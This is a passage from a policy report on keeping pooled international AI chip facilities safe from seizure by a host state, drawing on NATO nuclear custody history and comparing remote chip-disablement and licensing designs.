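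The agreement can also make seizure more expensive. After the 1979 embassy seizure in Tehran, American claimants were paid because Iranian money was already outside Iran. A chip agreement could require the host to deposit a bond abroad and forfeit it if the head of the international body certifies a breach. A bond alone would not stop a determined host, so the parties would also need technical controls and physical safeguards.

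### Model clauses

| Clause | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Owners keep title to their chips, and the international body administers them up to a fixed limit in H100-equivalents. | The host exploits a dispute over ownership, or upgrades quietly increase what it could seize. |
| The host may not copy or inspect model weights, whoever holds the files. | The host obtains a model without taking any chips. |
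| Host officials may enter without consent only for a fire, flood or rescue, with an inspector present and a deadline for leaving. | A false emergency turns into an occupation. |
| The host may not hold or take chips because of a tax, a debt or a court order. | The host seizes the site in stages. |
| The host may remove an inspector only after a finding of abuse and must admit a replacement. | The host expels the inspectors by accusing them of spying. |
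| Only people with full immunity hold the main administrator accounts. | The host forces local staff to hand over the system. |
| Host guards stay outside, and the international body controls the doors and alarms. | The guards take over before anyone notices. |
| The international body may remove chips at 14 days' notice, or immediately in an emergency, using transit rights it already holds. | The host or a neighbour traps the chips. |
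| Keeping inspectors out for 24 hours is a breach once the head of the international body certifies it. | Other states lose time to arbitration or a veto. |
| The host gives up any plea of necessity and may not rely on domestic emergency law. | The host presents a seizure as lawful. |
| The host forfeits a bond held abroad if it commits a certified breach. | The host ignores an order to pay compensation. |
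| Removal starts when the host gives notice of withdrawal, and all protections last until the final chip has left. | The host leaves the agreement and keeps the chips. |

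## What nuclear weapons stored on allied soil teach about locks and custody

Since the 1950s, the United States has kept some of its nuclear weapons in allied countries, where the host's army could surround the base and take them. American troops hold the weapons, coded locks obstruct anyone who gets past those troops, and permission to use a weapon has to come from outside the host country. No ally is publicly known to have seized one. But these weapons are few, they sit idle, and the hosts are friendly, so only part of that experience applies to AI chips.

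### Who controls the bombs

Under NATO nuclear sharing, the United States owns the weapons and some of its allies provide bases and aircraft. The long-standing hosts are Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Independent researchers have estimated that these five countries together host about 100 American B61 bombs. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots train to drop the bombs from their own countries' aircraft. Turkey's current role in the mission is less clear.

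In peacetime, small American units keep custody of the bombs. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes how a bomb would change hands in a war. NATO commanders would send the mission order to the allied squadron, and American commanders would separately send permission to the American custodians. The custodians would hand over the bomb only after valid orders had arrived through both channels. According to NATO, a mission would also need approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The host can therefore block a mission by refusing to fly it, but cannot lawfully start one.

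American law is one reason for this arrangement. Maxwell Taylor, John F. Kennedy's military adviser, wrote in his *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* that a president could not give allies nuclear weapons in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement that both houses of Congress had approved.

### Weak custody around 1960

American control of nuclear weapons on allied soil was once much weaker than the law implied. Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe. In Germany and Turkey they found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with ready-to-use American bombs. The only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a rifle. The sentry in Germany said he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

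The committee's staff were especially worried about Turkey, where the army had overthrown the government that May. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, show that the staff warned the State Department that coup leaders might seize poorly protected weapons and use them to threaten their rivals. The staff had also heard that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had twice almost ordered the weapons out of the country. Norstad denied this, saying that his headquarters had only checked that its routine evacuation plans were up to date.

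At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), chairman Chet Holifield described what the inspectors had found as "just a token custody". He recalled that Agnew had proposed an electronic lock under American control, in case someone seized the weapons in what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". The device became known as a permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents whoever holds the weapon from arming it without authorisation.

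According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, which committed the United States to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it assigned to NATO commands, including those that American forces would use.

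Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him a week earlier that such a lock could serve four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

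A pooled AI facility needs the fourth, and Wiesner warned that the locks of 1962 could not fully achieve it. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He told Kennedy that a crash programme to install simpler locks was technically possible, but he treated the choice as a matter of policy and recommended no option. Whatever Kennedy decided, Wiesner wanted research on better locks and on weapons that would destroy themselves.

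Military leaders feared that the locks could keep American troops from using their weapons in a war. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that this might happen if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications. Communications were poor, and the inspectors had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Committee members shared some of Lemnitzer's concern and saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships.

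Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the generals came to accept the locks because they could then move weapons close to the front without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them. An owner of AI chips might likewise accept a host for locked chips that it would otherwise have refused. If the locks then failed, the owner would lose chips it had sent only because they were locked.

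The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority, but installation was slow. According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no PALs in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

### What the locks do

The first PALs were simple. Under the crash programme that Wiesner outlined, bombs and warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. This lock was hard to fit to some weapons. For certain bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

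Later PALs use codes of 6 or 12 digits. Different codes can unlock different groups of weapons, so a commander can release some and leave the rest locked. After too many wrong codes, the weapon permanently disables itself. A thief with unlimited tries would eventually find a six-digit code, but one with only ten tries would have a 1 in 100,000 chance, since there are a million possible codes.

Designers also had to stop people from bypassing the lock. They moved it deep inside the weapon, where reaching it meant taking the weapon apart, and added protective layers that sense tampering. The Department of Defense describes systems that can respond to tampering by disabling critical parts of the warhead. Custodians can also disable these parts themselves, using a feature called command disablement.

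Even so, the Department of Defense claims only that PALs "delay" a deliberate attempt to set off a weapon without permission. Bellovin is more confident about the newest type and found no sign that anyone could bypass it. But he worked only from public documents and admits he knows nothing definite about how PALs work.

A strong lock also gives little protection if the code is easy to obtain. Wiesner noted that commanders could give the code to the American custodian beside the weapon, but this would return control to the level that had worried the committee. Bellovin repeats a claim, which the US Air Force has denied, that the launch code for missiles in the United States was once eight zeros. A data centre's operators would also be tempted to choose convenience over security, because every delay in unlocking chips would cost them money.

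### Vaults and guards

Guards and vaults protect a nuclear bomb by making its lock hard to reach. Since about 1990, the US Air Force has kept its nuclear bombs in Europe in vaults under the floors of aircraft shelters. Each vault can hold up to four bombs. A raider would have to get onto the base, enter the shelter, open the vault and then defeat the bomb's coded lock, called a permissive action link (PAL).

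American custodians control access to the bombs, while host troops usually guard the outside of the base. This saves American manpower but makes outer security depend on the host. In 2008 a US Air Force review found that most of the European sites needed considerable extra resources to meet American security standards. Some hosts were using conscripts who served only nine months.

These layers protect against different people. Host troops can stop a terrorist group at the fence, but they are no protection if their own government orders a seizure. The vault and the American custodians would slow those troops down, but probably not for long against a whole army, which would then have only the lock left to defeat.

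### Greece and Turkey in 1974

On 15 July 1974, Greece's military government organised a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. Greece and Turkey both belonged to NATO and hosted American nuclear weapons, and they were now close to war with each other.

The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, records that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger responded to Turkey's invasion of Cyprus with an order about aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. Censors have removed the words explaining what he wanted done. The order probably concerned nuclear weapons, because Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary during the crisis that those in both countries "had been secured". According to the history, Schlesinger received reports that the Turks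 were not cooperating fully.

Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff over American nuclear weapons between the army and the air force of either Greece or Turkey, without saying which. If he is right, the custodians faced a threat from rival forces within the host state. Neither document shows that the Greek or Turkish government tried to take a weapon.

The concern returned in 1975, after Congress cut off military aid to Turkey over the invasion. Turkey closed most American installations but left Incirlik air base open. That August, Schlesinger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General George Brown, discussed the weapons with President Gerald Ford. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons, to avoid what he called a "nasty incident".

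Brown said that a couple of Turks had "wandered into these areas", presumably the weapons stores. The American officer in charge was allowed to fire if he could not reach anyone outside. Brown wanted stricter instructions, under which the officer would shoot only if he faced an obvious raid. The Turkish government never tried to seize the weapons, and it restored American access to the closed installations in 1978.

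The locks cannot explain much of this outcome, since some weapons did not have them in 1974. The hosts' continuing interest in their alliance with Washington probably mattered more. Armed custodians also created a danger, because a lost soldier could have started a battle between allies.

### Incirlik during the 2016 coup attempt

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik, a Turkish base that American forces also use, refuelled fighter jets flown by the plotters. As the coup collapsed, the Turkish authorities closed the airspace around the base, cut its mains electricity and arrested its Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. American forces there relied on generators for about a week.

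No public evidence shows that anyone tried to reach the nuclear weapons at Incirlik. The number of weapons there is secret, but the National Security Archive unofficially put it at 50 in 2019, and researchers at the Federation of American Scientists have since estimated 20 to 30.

The arrest showed that the host officer in charge of protection can himself be a suspect. If the coup had divided the base, the Americans might not have known which Turkish troops to trust. The government that ended the coup also took away, at least for a time, the mains power and permission to fly that any evacuation would have needed.

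Stored bombs need hardly any electricity, but a data centre cannot run without it. A power cut would stop the chips and also shut down the inspectors' cameras and alarms, unless these had their own supply. A host could cut the power during a real emergency, send in troops while the cameras were off, and restore the power once it controlled the building. The inspectors therefore need independent power for their equipment and an outside communications link that the host's electricity company cannot switch off.

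### How chips differ from bombs

A nuclear bomb can stay locked while it is stored in a host country because nobody there needs to use it, but a working AI chip has to stay unlocked for months. If the host seizes a data centre during a lawful training run, the chips are already authorised, and a lock helps only once that authorisation expires or someone outside withdraws it. Chips in a guarded store are much more like bombs, since their owner can lock them before they arrive and never unlock them there.

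A bomb's lock also has a more clearly defined task than a chip's. Bellovin advises designers of computer security to find the one path that every use must follow and block it. A bomb's lock does this by interrupting the arming circuits, without which nobody can set the bomb off. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one, so a simple lock has to stop both or neither. Stopping only the forbidden work requires knowing what the chips are doing, and after a seizure the host will have expelled the inspectors who could have checked.

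Occasional lock failures are much less serious for chips than for nuclear weapons, at least if the danger comes from a very large training run. Incirlik may hold a few dozen bombs, and a single failed lock there could give someone a nuclear weapon. If 1 percent of the locks failed in a store of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the host would have the equivalent of 1,000 working H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, these would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, but would need almost 16 years to match the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4.

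A weakness common to every chip would be far worse. Chips of the same model are likely to have the same lock, so one stolen key or design flaw might open all 100,000. Separate codes for each batch, like the military's separate codes for groups of weapons, would limit the damage from a stolen key but not from a design flaw.

Recovering seized chips also achieves less than recovering a stolen bomb. If American troops recover a bomb before anyone uses it, the danger is over, but the host may already have trained a model on the chips and can keep a copy of the model's weights after the chips are gone. To prevent a training run the size of Grok 4's, other states would have to recover or disable 100,000 working H100-equivalents within 58 days.

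A lock on a nuclear weapon only has to hold until American forces can recover the weapon. In 1974, 1975 and 2016 the host government still wanted to remain an American ally, and American troops were already on its soil. A host that has seized a pooled facility has broken with the owner, who may have no troops nearby. Recovering the chips might require an invasion, which other states may be unwilling to attempt. The host's engineers could then work on the locks for years, so the locks may have to hold until the chips wear out.

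Chips are easier to lock than nuclear weapons because a data centre that stops by mistake mostly loses money, whereas Lemnitzer worried that locks would leave soldiers defenceless in a nuclear war. Designers can therefore let chips stop whenever authorisation is missing. The losses could still be large enough for owners to resist strict locks. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's revenue estimate, a false alarm that closed a busy 100-megawatt site for a day would cost more than $6 million.

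### Lessons that apply to pooled facilities

#### Build the lock in at the factory

Wiesner wanted the electronics of every future weapon to include a lock, so that locking it would always be an option. Adding locks to existing weapons was meant to be a quick fix, but some weapons still had none 12 years later. The United States had around 7,000 nuclear weapons in Europe by the late 1960s, and a single large data centre can hold many times that number of chips. A pooling scheme should therefore send a risky host only chips that left the factory with a lock, and keep older chips where they are or put them in storage. This would delay the scheme until secure built-in mechanisms are ready.

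#### Give each layer of custody to different people

The host's guards can protect the fence, while the international body controls the building and someone outside the country holds the codes that unlock the chips. No one person should control more than one of these layers. If one administrator can open the doors and unlock the chips, the host has to threaten only that administrator. The international body's staff will also be less able to resist a seizure than the American custodians in Turkey, who carried weapons and were backed by an army. Unarmed inspectors can raise an alarm but can't stop soldiers from entering, so the locks on the chips have to provide more of the protection.

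#### Keep authorisation outside the host country

Under NATO's two separate chains of command, neither the host nor the American custodians can use a bomb on their own authority. A pooled facility could copy this by requiring approval from two bodies in different countries before a large group of chips starts work. The host would still control the cables entering the building and could cut them to block an order to stop, so the chips need to stop when permission does not arrive.

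#### Plan to recover the chips or disable them

Recovering bombs is fairly easy if the host agrees. Fifty B61s weigh less than 20 tonnes, so one large cargo plane could carry them. Moving 100,000 H100s would take at least a dozen such planes. A host that objects could also block the flights by closing its airspace, as the Turkish authorities did at Incirlik within hours of the 2016 coup attempt.

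Recalling weapons can also offend the host. Before the United States sent Jupiter missiles to Turkey, Henry Owen, a State Department official, warned that it could not easily recall them if an irresponsible government came to power. When the United States withdrew them in 1963, the Turkish defence minister worried about his country's confidence in its ally. A pooling agreement could avoid some of this offence by scheduling regular removals from the start, so that taking chips out would not look like an accusation.

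An owner who cannot get the chips out must be able to disable them in place. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey did not yet have PALs. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. The commander received this order in advance because he might not have had time to ask for it. The custodians of a pooled facility would need similar authority, with clear rules about when to use it. Loose rules could lead them to wreck a lawful data centre over a broken cable, but if they had to wait for approval, they might lose control of the building first.

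## Disabling chips from a distance

An owner that cannot defend a seized data centre or fly the hardware out could still try to disable the chips from abroad (remote disablement). Like the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, remote disablement is meant to make the hardware useless to whoever holds it. The host will probably cut the cables soon after its troops enter the building, so a good design has to work when no messages get through.

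### Shutdown commands

In the simplest design, the owner, the manufacturer or a government holds a secret key and uses it to sign a message that shuts down the chips. The chips accept only messages signed with that key, and they stop within seconds of receiving one. They keep running if the host has already cut the cables, because the message can't reach them.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting chips with a secure processor that enforces agreed rules. It concludes that the only reliable way to disable chips remotely is to make them depend on a permission that expires, because whoever has the chips can block a stop signal.

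A disabling command also endangers lawful users, because anyone who stole the key could stop every chip that responds to the command, in every country. An owner might still want one as a first step, in case the host is slow to cut the cables.

### Operating licences

An operating licence is a time-limited digital authorisation without which a chip stops or slows. Renewal would work roughly as follows:

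1. The chip generates a new random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which is outside the host country.
2. The issuer confirms that the site is still under inspection, then uses a secret key to sign a licence containing that number.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer built into it. The public key can recognise a genuine licence but cannot create one, so the host gains nothing by reading it.
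4. The chip works until the licence runs out.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old licence. If the host cuts communications, the chips work until their current licence runs out and then stop.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks spread across each chip. Each block would make this check separately and control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Renewal would also require about 10 kilobytes of output, which is very little but may worry operators who keep a data centre off the internet to stop anyone smuggling data out.

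A licence can limit the amount of computing instead of the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests giving each chip a fixed budget of operations, after which its user has to ask a regulator or treaty body for more. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip, a site with 100,000 chips could do 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the MIRI draft's limit for a training run. But a host could save its budget and use it months later, whereas a time limit runs out whether or not the chips are used. Chips in storage should therefore have neither a budget nor a current licence.

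A chip should also stop working completely when its license expires. Ansari describes a scheme in which an unlicensed chip instead falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would still do as much work as 1,000 unrestricted ones.

### How much computing a licence leaves

The computing that remains after renewal stops is

remaining FLOP = number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds left on the licence

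The table applies this to 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. It assumes the host seizes the site just after a renewal, since the host can choose when to act.

| Licence length | Computing left | Compared with the 10²⁴ limit | Share of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9 times | 1.7% |
| 1 week | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 60 times | 12% |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 259 times | 52% |

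All three licences would let the host pass the legal limit; a licence would have to last less than 2.8 hours to prevent that. A one-day licence would keep the host far below the computing used in the largest known training run, but a 30-day licence would allow more computing than Epoch AI's highest estimate for Claude Opus 4.

As algorithms improve, each of these licences becomes more dangerous. If the historical trend continued for two more years, a host could match Grok 4's capability with about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a one-week licence would be enough. To keep a seizer's capability constant, the issuer would have to shorten the licence by two-thirds each year. A one-day licence would shrink to eight hours after one year and less than three hours after two.

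The issuer also has to know about the seizure. If it renewed licences automatically until someone certified a breach, and certification took 24 hours, a one-day licence could leave the host with two days of computing, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A safer rule is to renew only after the inspectors confirm that they still have access. The host might force them to send a false confirmation, so the issuer should check it against camera feeds and other evidence.

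Unlike a limit on training, a licence restricts everything the chips do, including running an existing model. This is useful if the host has a model that can do AI research. But nobody knows how much such a model would achieve in 30 days, which is another reason to keep licences short.

#### The cost of stopping by mistake

Short licences create more opportunities for error, since a one-day licence must be renewed 365 times a year. If one renewal in a thousand failed and each failure stopped the site for a day, the owner would lose about 0.1 percent of its revenue. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a 100-megawatt site earns $200 million a month, so the loss would be about $2.4 million a year. The chips could request a new licence several hours early to give technicians time to fix a fault. The new licence would have to replace the old one, or the host could add the two together and get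 more computing time.

Mistaken stops would be more serious if hospitals or electricity companies relied on the models running at the site. A fault at the issuer could also stop every pooled facility in the world at once, so the issuer would need a backup in another country. Even so, at a site large enough to train a dangerous model, failing to stop the chips after a seizure is worse than stopping them by mistake. The owner can restart chips that stopped by mistake, but it can't take back a model that the host has already trained and copied.

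### Licences that several states must approve

A licence from a single issuer gives that issuer great power over the host. The third design divides this power by requiring signatures from several governments. Each government keeps its own secret key, and the chips count the valid signatures before they start.

Two ideas from MIRI could be combined into such a licence. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms so that owners could use more of their chips with fewer inspections. In an earlier MIRI survey, Scher and Thiergart consider chips that run only what an international authority has approved, and estimate that these would take two to six years to develop. Because the United States and China would lead the coalition, the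 combined licence could require signatures from both governments.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the survey describes a second computer attached to each chip, which would handle monitoring and other governance tasks. It would have to be secure, but it might be easier to make than the AI chip because it would have less work to do.

If the host cuts communications, a licence that needs several governments' signatures expires just like a licence that needs one. But the chips also need a rule for when a government does not answer. Treating silence as refusal is safer against seizure, because if silence counted as consent, a host could get its licence by cutting off the governments that would refuse. However, this rule lets any one government stop the site by doing nothing, and an equipment failure on its side would have the same effect, so each government needs a reliable backup.

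A more advanced licence could authorise only particular model weights or a particular training run. It could let a pooled facility keep running approved old models but not train new ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves this feature and approval by several parties to future work.

### Location checks tied to operation

The fourth design requires a chip to prove where it is before it can work. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Combining the timings from several servers gives an estimate of its position. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require new chips to work only if they can securely confirm their location this way.

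This design protects against a host that moves the chips to a secret site. It does very little against a host that seizes them where they are, because they are still in the approved place. The host would cut every connection except the one to the timing servers, since without that one the chips would stop at the next check.

This design relies on a key inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign its answers. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Current methods of locating chips are also imprecise. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up's test that located an H100 to within 500 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Luxembourg would include Paris, Amsterdam and Frankfurt.

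| Design | If the host cuts communications | Who holds the keys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | The chips keep running | The owner, manufacturer or a government | The host blocks the command, or a thief sends a false one |
| Operating licence | The chips stop when the licence expires | One issuer outside the host country | The host can use the remaining time, and the issuer can blackmail the host |
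| Licence from several states | The chips stop when the licence expires | Several governments | Governments may collude with the host or fail to answer |
| Location check | The chips stop at the next check | Each chip has its own key | The chips pass the check if the host leaves them in place |

### How ready the mechanisms are

Governments could not require most of these designs today. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. Hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences are in the third category, "requires R&D", which means they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Control of training runs by several parties is in the lowest, "speculative". Software-only location checks rate higher. Ansari thinks engineers could make them work in the near term without fundamental research, and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen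 timing servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

Designers of AI agreements often rely on the less mature mechanisms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include licences that chips can check offline. The paper also describes cutting all power to a facility as a reliable last resort, since the operator can do it from a single point. This is reliable only while the operator obeys the agreement, because the host controls the power switch after a seizure.

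A 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues estimated that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop. MIRI adopted the estimate in 2025 and counted the years from then, because it knew of no significant progress since the report. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* say that less secure versions might take only months, and that the estimate is for a state that might secretly try to defeat the mechanisms but would face major consequences if caught. A host that has openly seized a data centre has already accepted those consequences, so a lock that could withstand such a host might take longer to develop.

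#### Resistance to tampering

The same difficulty affects Ansari's recommended security standard. Ansari argues that the lock should cost a company more to defeat than to obey, and that tampering by a government should leave evidence for inspectors to find, but that governments should not expect a chip nobody can ever defeat. That standard works for secret cheating, but evidence does not help after a seizure, when the inspectors are gone and everyone already knows that the host has broken the agreement.

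Scale is a better protection, because even a state with a specialised laboratory would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one at a time. A host that unlocked 100 chips a day would need almost three years to unlock 100,000. Ansari considers a weakness introduced during design or manufacture more serious, since every chip would share it. Designers can also make a chip erase its secrets or permanently disable itself if it detects an intrusion. But the designers of the secure processor admit that early versions may have to compromise on security.

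### Chips that already exist

A new lock does not cover chips that companies have already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Nvidia's H100 has some useful features, including a secure start-up process and counters that record how many operations it performs. Ansari notes that Nvidia designed the security features to protect cloud customers who share hardware. They do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it.

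Waiting for new chips would be slow. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, then another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest that retrofitting, which means adding a secure device to an existing chip, might take only one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years.

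Retrofitting all 20.2 million chips within two years would mean fitting almost 28,000 devices a day. A pooling scheme could start with the chips it planned to send abroad, because the owner could modify them before shipment. The chip would have to be unable to run without the device, since a host could otherwise remove it. Chips that engineers cannot modify securely should stay with their owner or go into storage.

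### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors (hidden ways into a device) and should never have them. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Reber argued that a deliberate weakness would give hackers and hostile governments something to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He compared this to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the government access to users' communications and turned out to have a security flaw. He accepted features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses to turn them on.

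The objection is strongest against a shutdown command, since a stolen key could stop chips around the world. If chips instead needed an operating licence, a thief with the key could keep them running but could not order them to stop. Hackers could still stop chips by keeping the issuer offline until the licences expired, which would take up to a day with one-day licences and up to a month with 30-day licences. Reber's argument about user choice is harder to answer, because a host that could turn the lock off could do so after seizing the chips.

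Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, the main American bill on this subject, in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track their most advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected a prohibited user had them. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. The bill would not require a kill switch. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that it would reveal where a diverted chip was but not disable it.

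Nvidia's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

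On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That coverage is good evidence that a company can check the location of cooperative customers' chips on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether anyone can stop chips from working after a government has seized them.

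The Senate put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The act was still pending on 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an advocate of AI safety laws put the chance of Congress passing at least a couple of the proposed chip measures as high as 65 percent. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. That would be much closer to the protection a pooled facility needs, although the United States alone might control the licences.

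### Remote locks on other machines

In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could disable ASML's most advanced lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. Nobody has used the shutdown in a war, and Bloomberg did not explain how it would work if an invader had already cut the factory's communications. The machines also need frequent maintenance, so an invader without ASML's help might struggle to keep them running even if the shutdown failed.

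In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The owners could track the machines by satellite positioning and locked them remotely. CNN reported, citing a local businessman, that some of the machinery travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the combine harvesters. The businessman also said that the thieves could still sell the machines for parts and had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock.

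The harvesters are encouraging evidence that a lock can stop people who did not plan for it. A government seizing an AI data centre would probably know about the lock and have engineers ready. It would also have much more to gain from breaking the lock.

### Blackmail and seizure

A remote lock that protects the chips' owner against seizure also lets the owner cut off the host. A government that paid for a data centre, connected it to the grid and let its hospitals rely on it would not want a foreign government to be able to switch it off during a trade dispute. Kellerman argues that tracking and disabling chips would give the United States enormous power over other countries. He compares this to European worries about the American F-35 fighter jet, which has no kill switch but depends on American maintenance, software and intelligence. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai raises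 a similar concern that location checks could bring servers at European and Asian research institutions within reach of American regulators.

A 30-day licence gives an innocent host a month to negotiate before its chips stop, but it also gives a host that has seized the chips a month of computing. Requiring signatures from several states is a better way to reduce both risks than changing the licence's length, if the parties choose the right number of signatures.

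Suppose five states other than the host hold keys. Each has a 10 percent chance of signing for a host that has seized its chips, and a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign for a host that has done nothing wrong. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a seizing host keeps its licence | Chance that an innocent host loses its licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
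| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Suppose, for illustration, that a single key holder would have a 10 percent chance of making either mistake. Requiring signatures from three of five such states would reduce both chances to less than 1 percent. A majority rule has this advantage whenever the states are fairly reliable and decide independently. If the host held one of the five keys, it would need only two other states to sign, and its chance of keeping its licence after a seizure would rise to about 5 percent.

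Much of the benefit disappears if the states do not decide independently. If three of the five always followed the United States, it could protect a host that had seized the chips on its territory, or shut down the chips of a host that had not. The parties would need to include states from opposing alliances and some from neither.

Shared keys also depend on trust in the manufacturer. The chip's designer could add its own secret key, and the other governments might never find it. According to Ansari, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends publishing the secure processor's design so that outsiders can examine it. Inspectors would also have to cut open a random sample of chips to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

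A small host might accept a majority rule as an answer to both fears, since the host would otherwise depend on a single supplier. The United States and China would find the rule much harder to accept, because each would have to let foreign governments shut down data centres on its own soil, including those its economy relied on most. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the parties take turns placing some of their chips under binding controls. If the United States locked a tenth of its chips and China then did the same, each could see how the other used its keys before locking any more.

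## Keeping parts separate and making a seized site unusable

A host that gets past the locks on its chips still needs a complete data centre to run them. A denial measure is a physical arrangement that makes a seized facility useless or slow to restart, such as storing the chips in one country and the switches that connect them in another. Owners can arrange some of these measures years before a crisis. Others depend on what guards and technicians do as troops enter the building, or on how long the host must wait for replacement parts.

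Denial measures only have to delay the host until other states can respond. Suppose those states need 90 days. A host with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 58 days of computing to match Grok 4's training run, so the measures have to add only 32 days. But if the host wants to run an existing model, the measures have to provide nearly all of the 90 days.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

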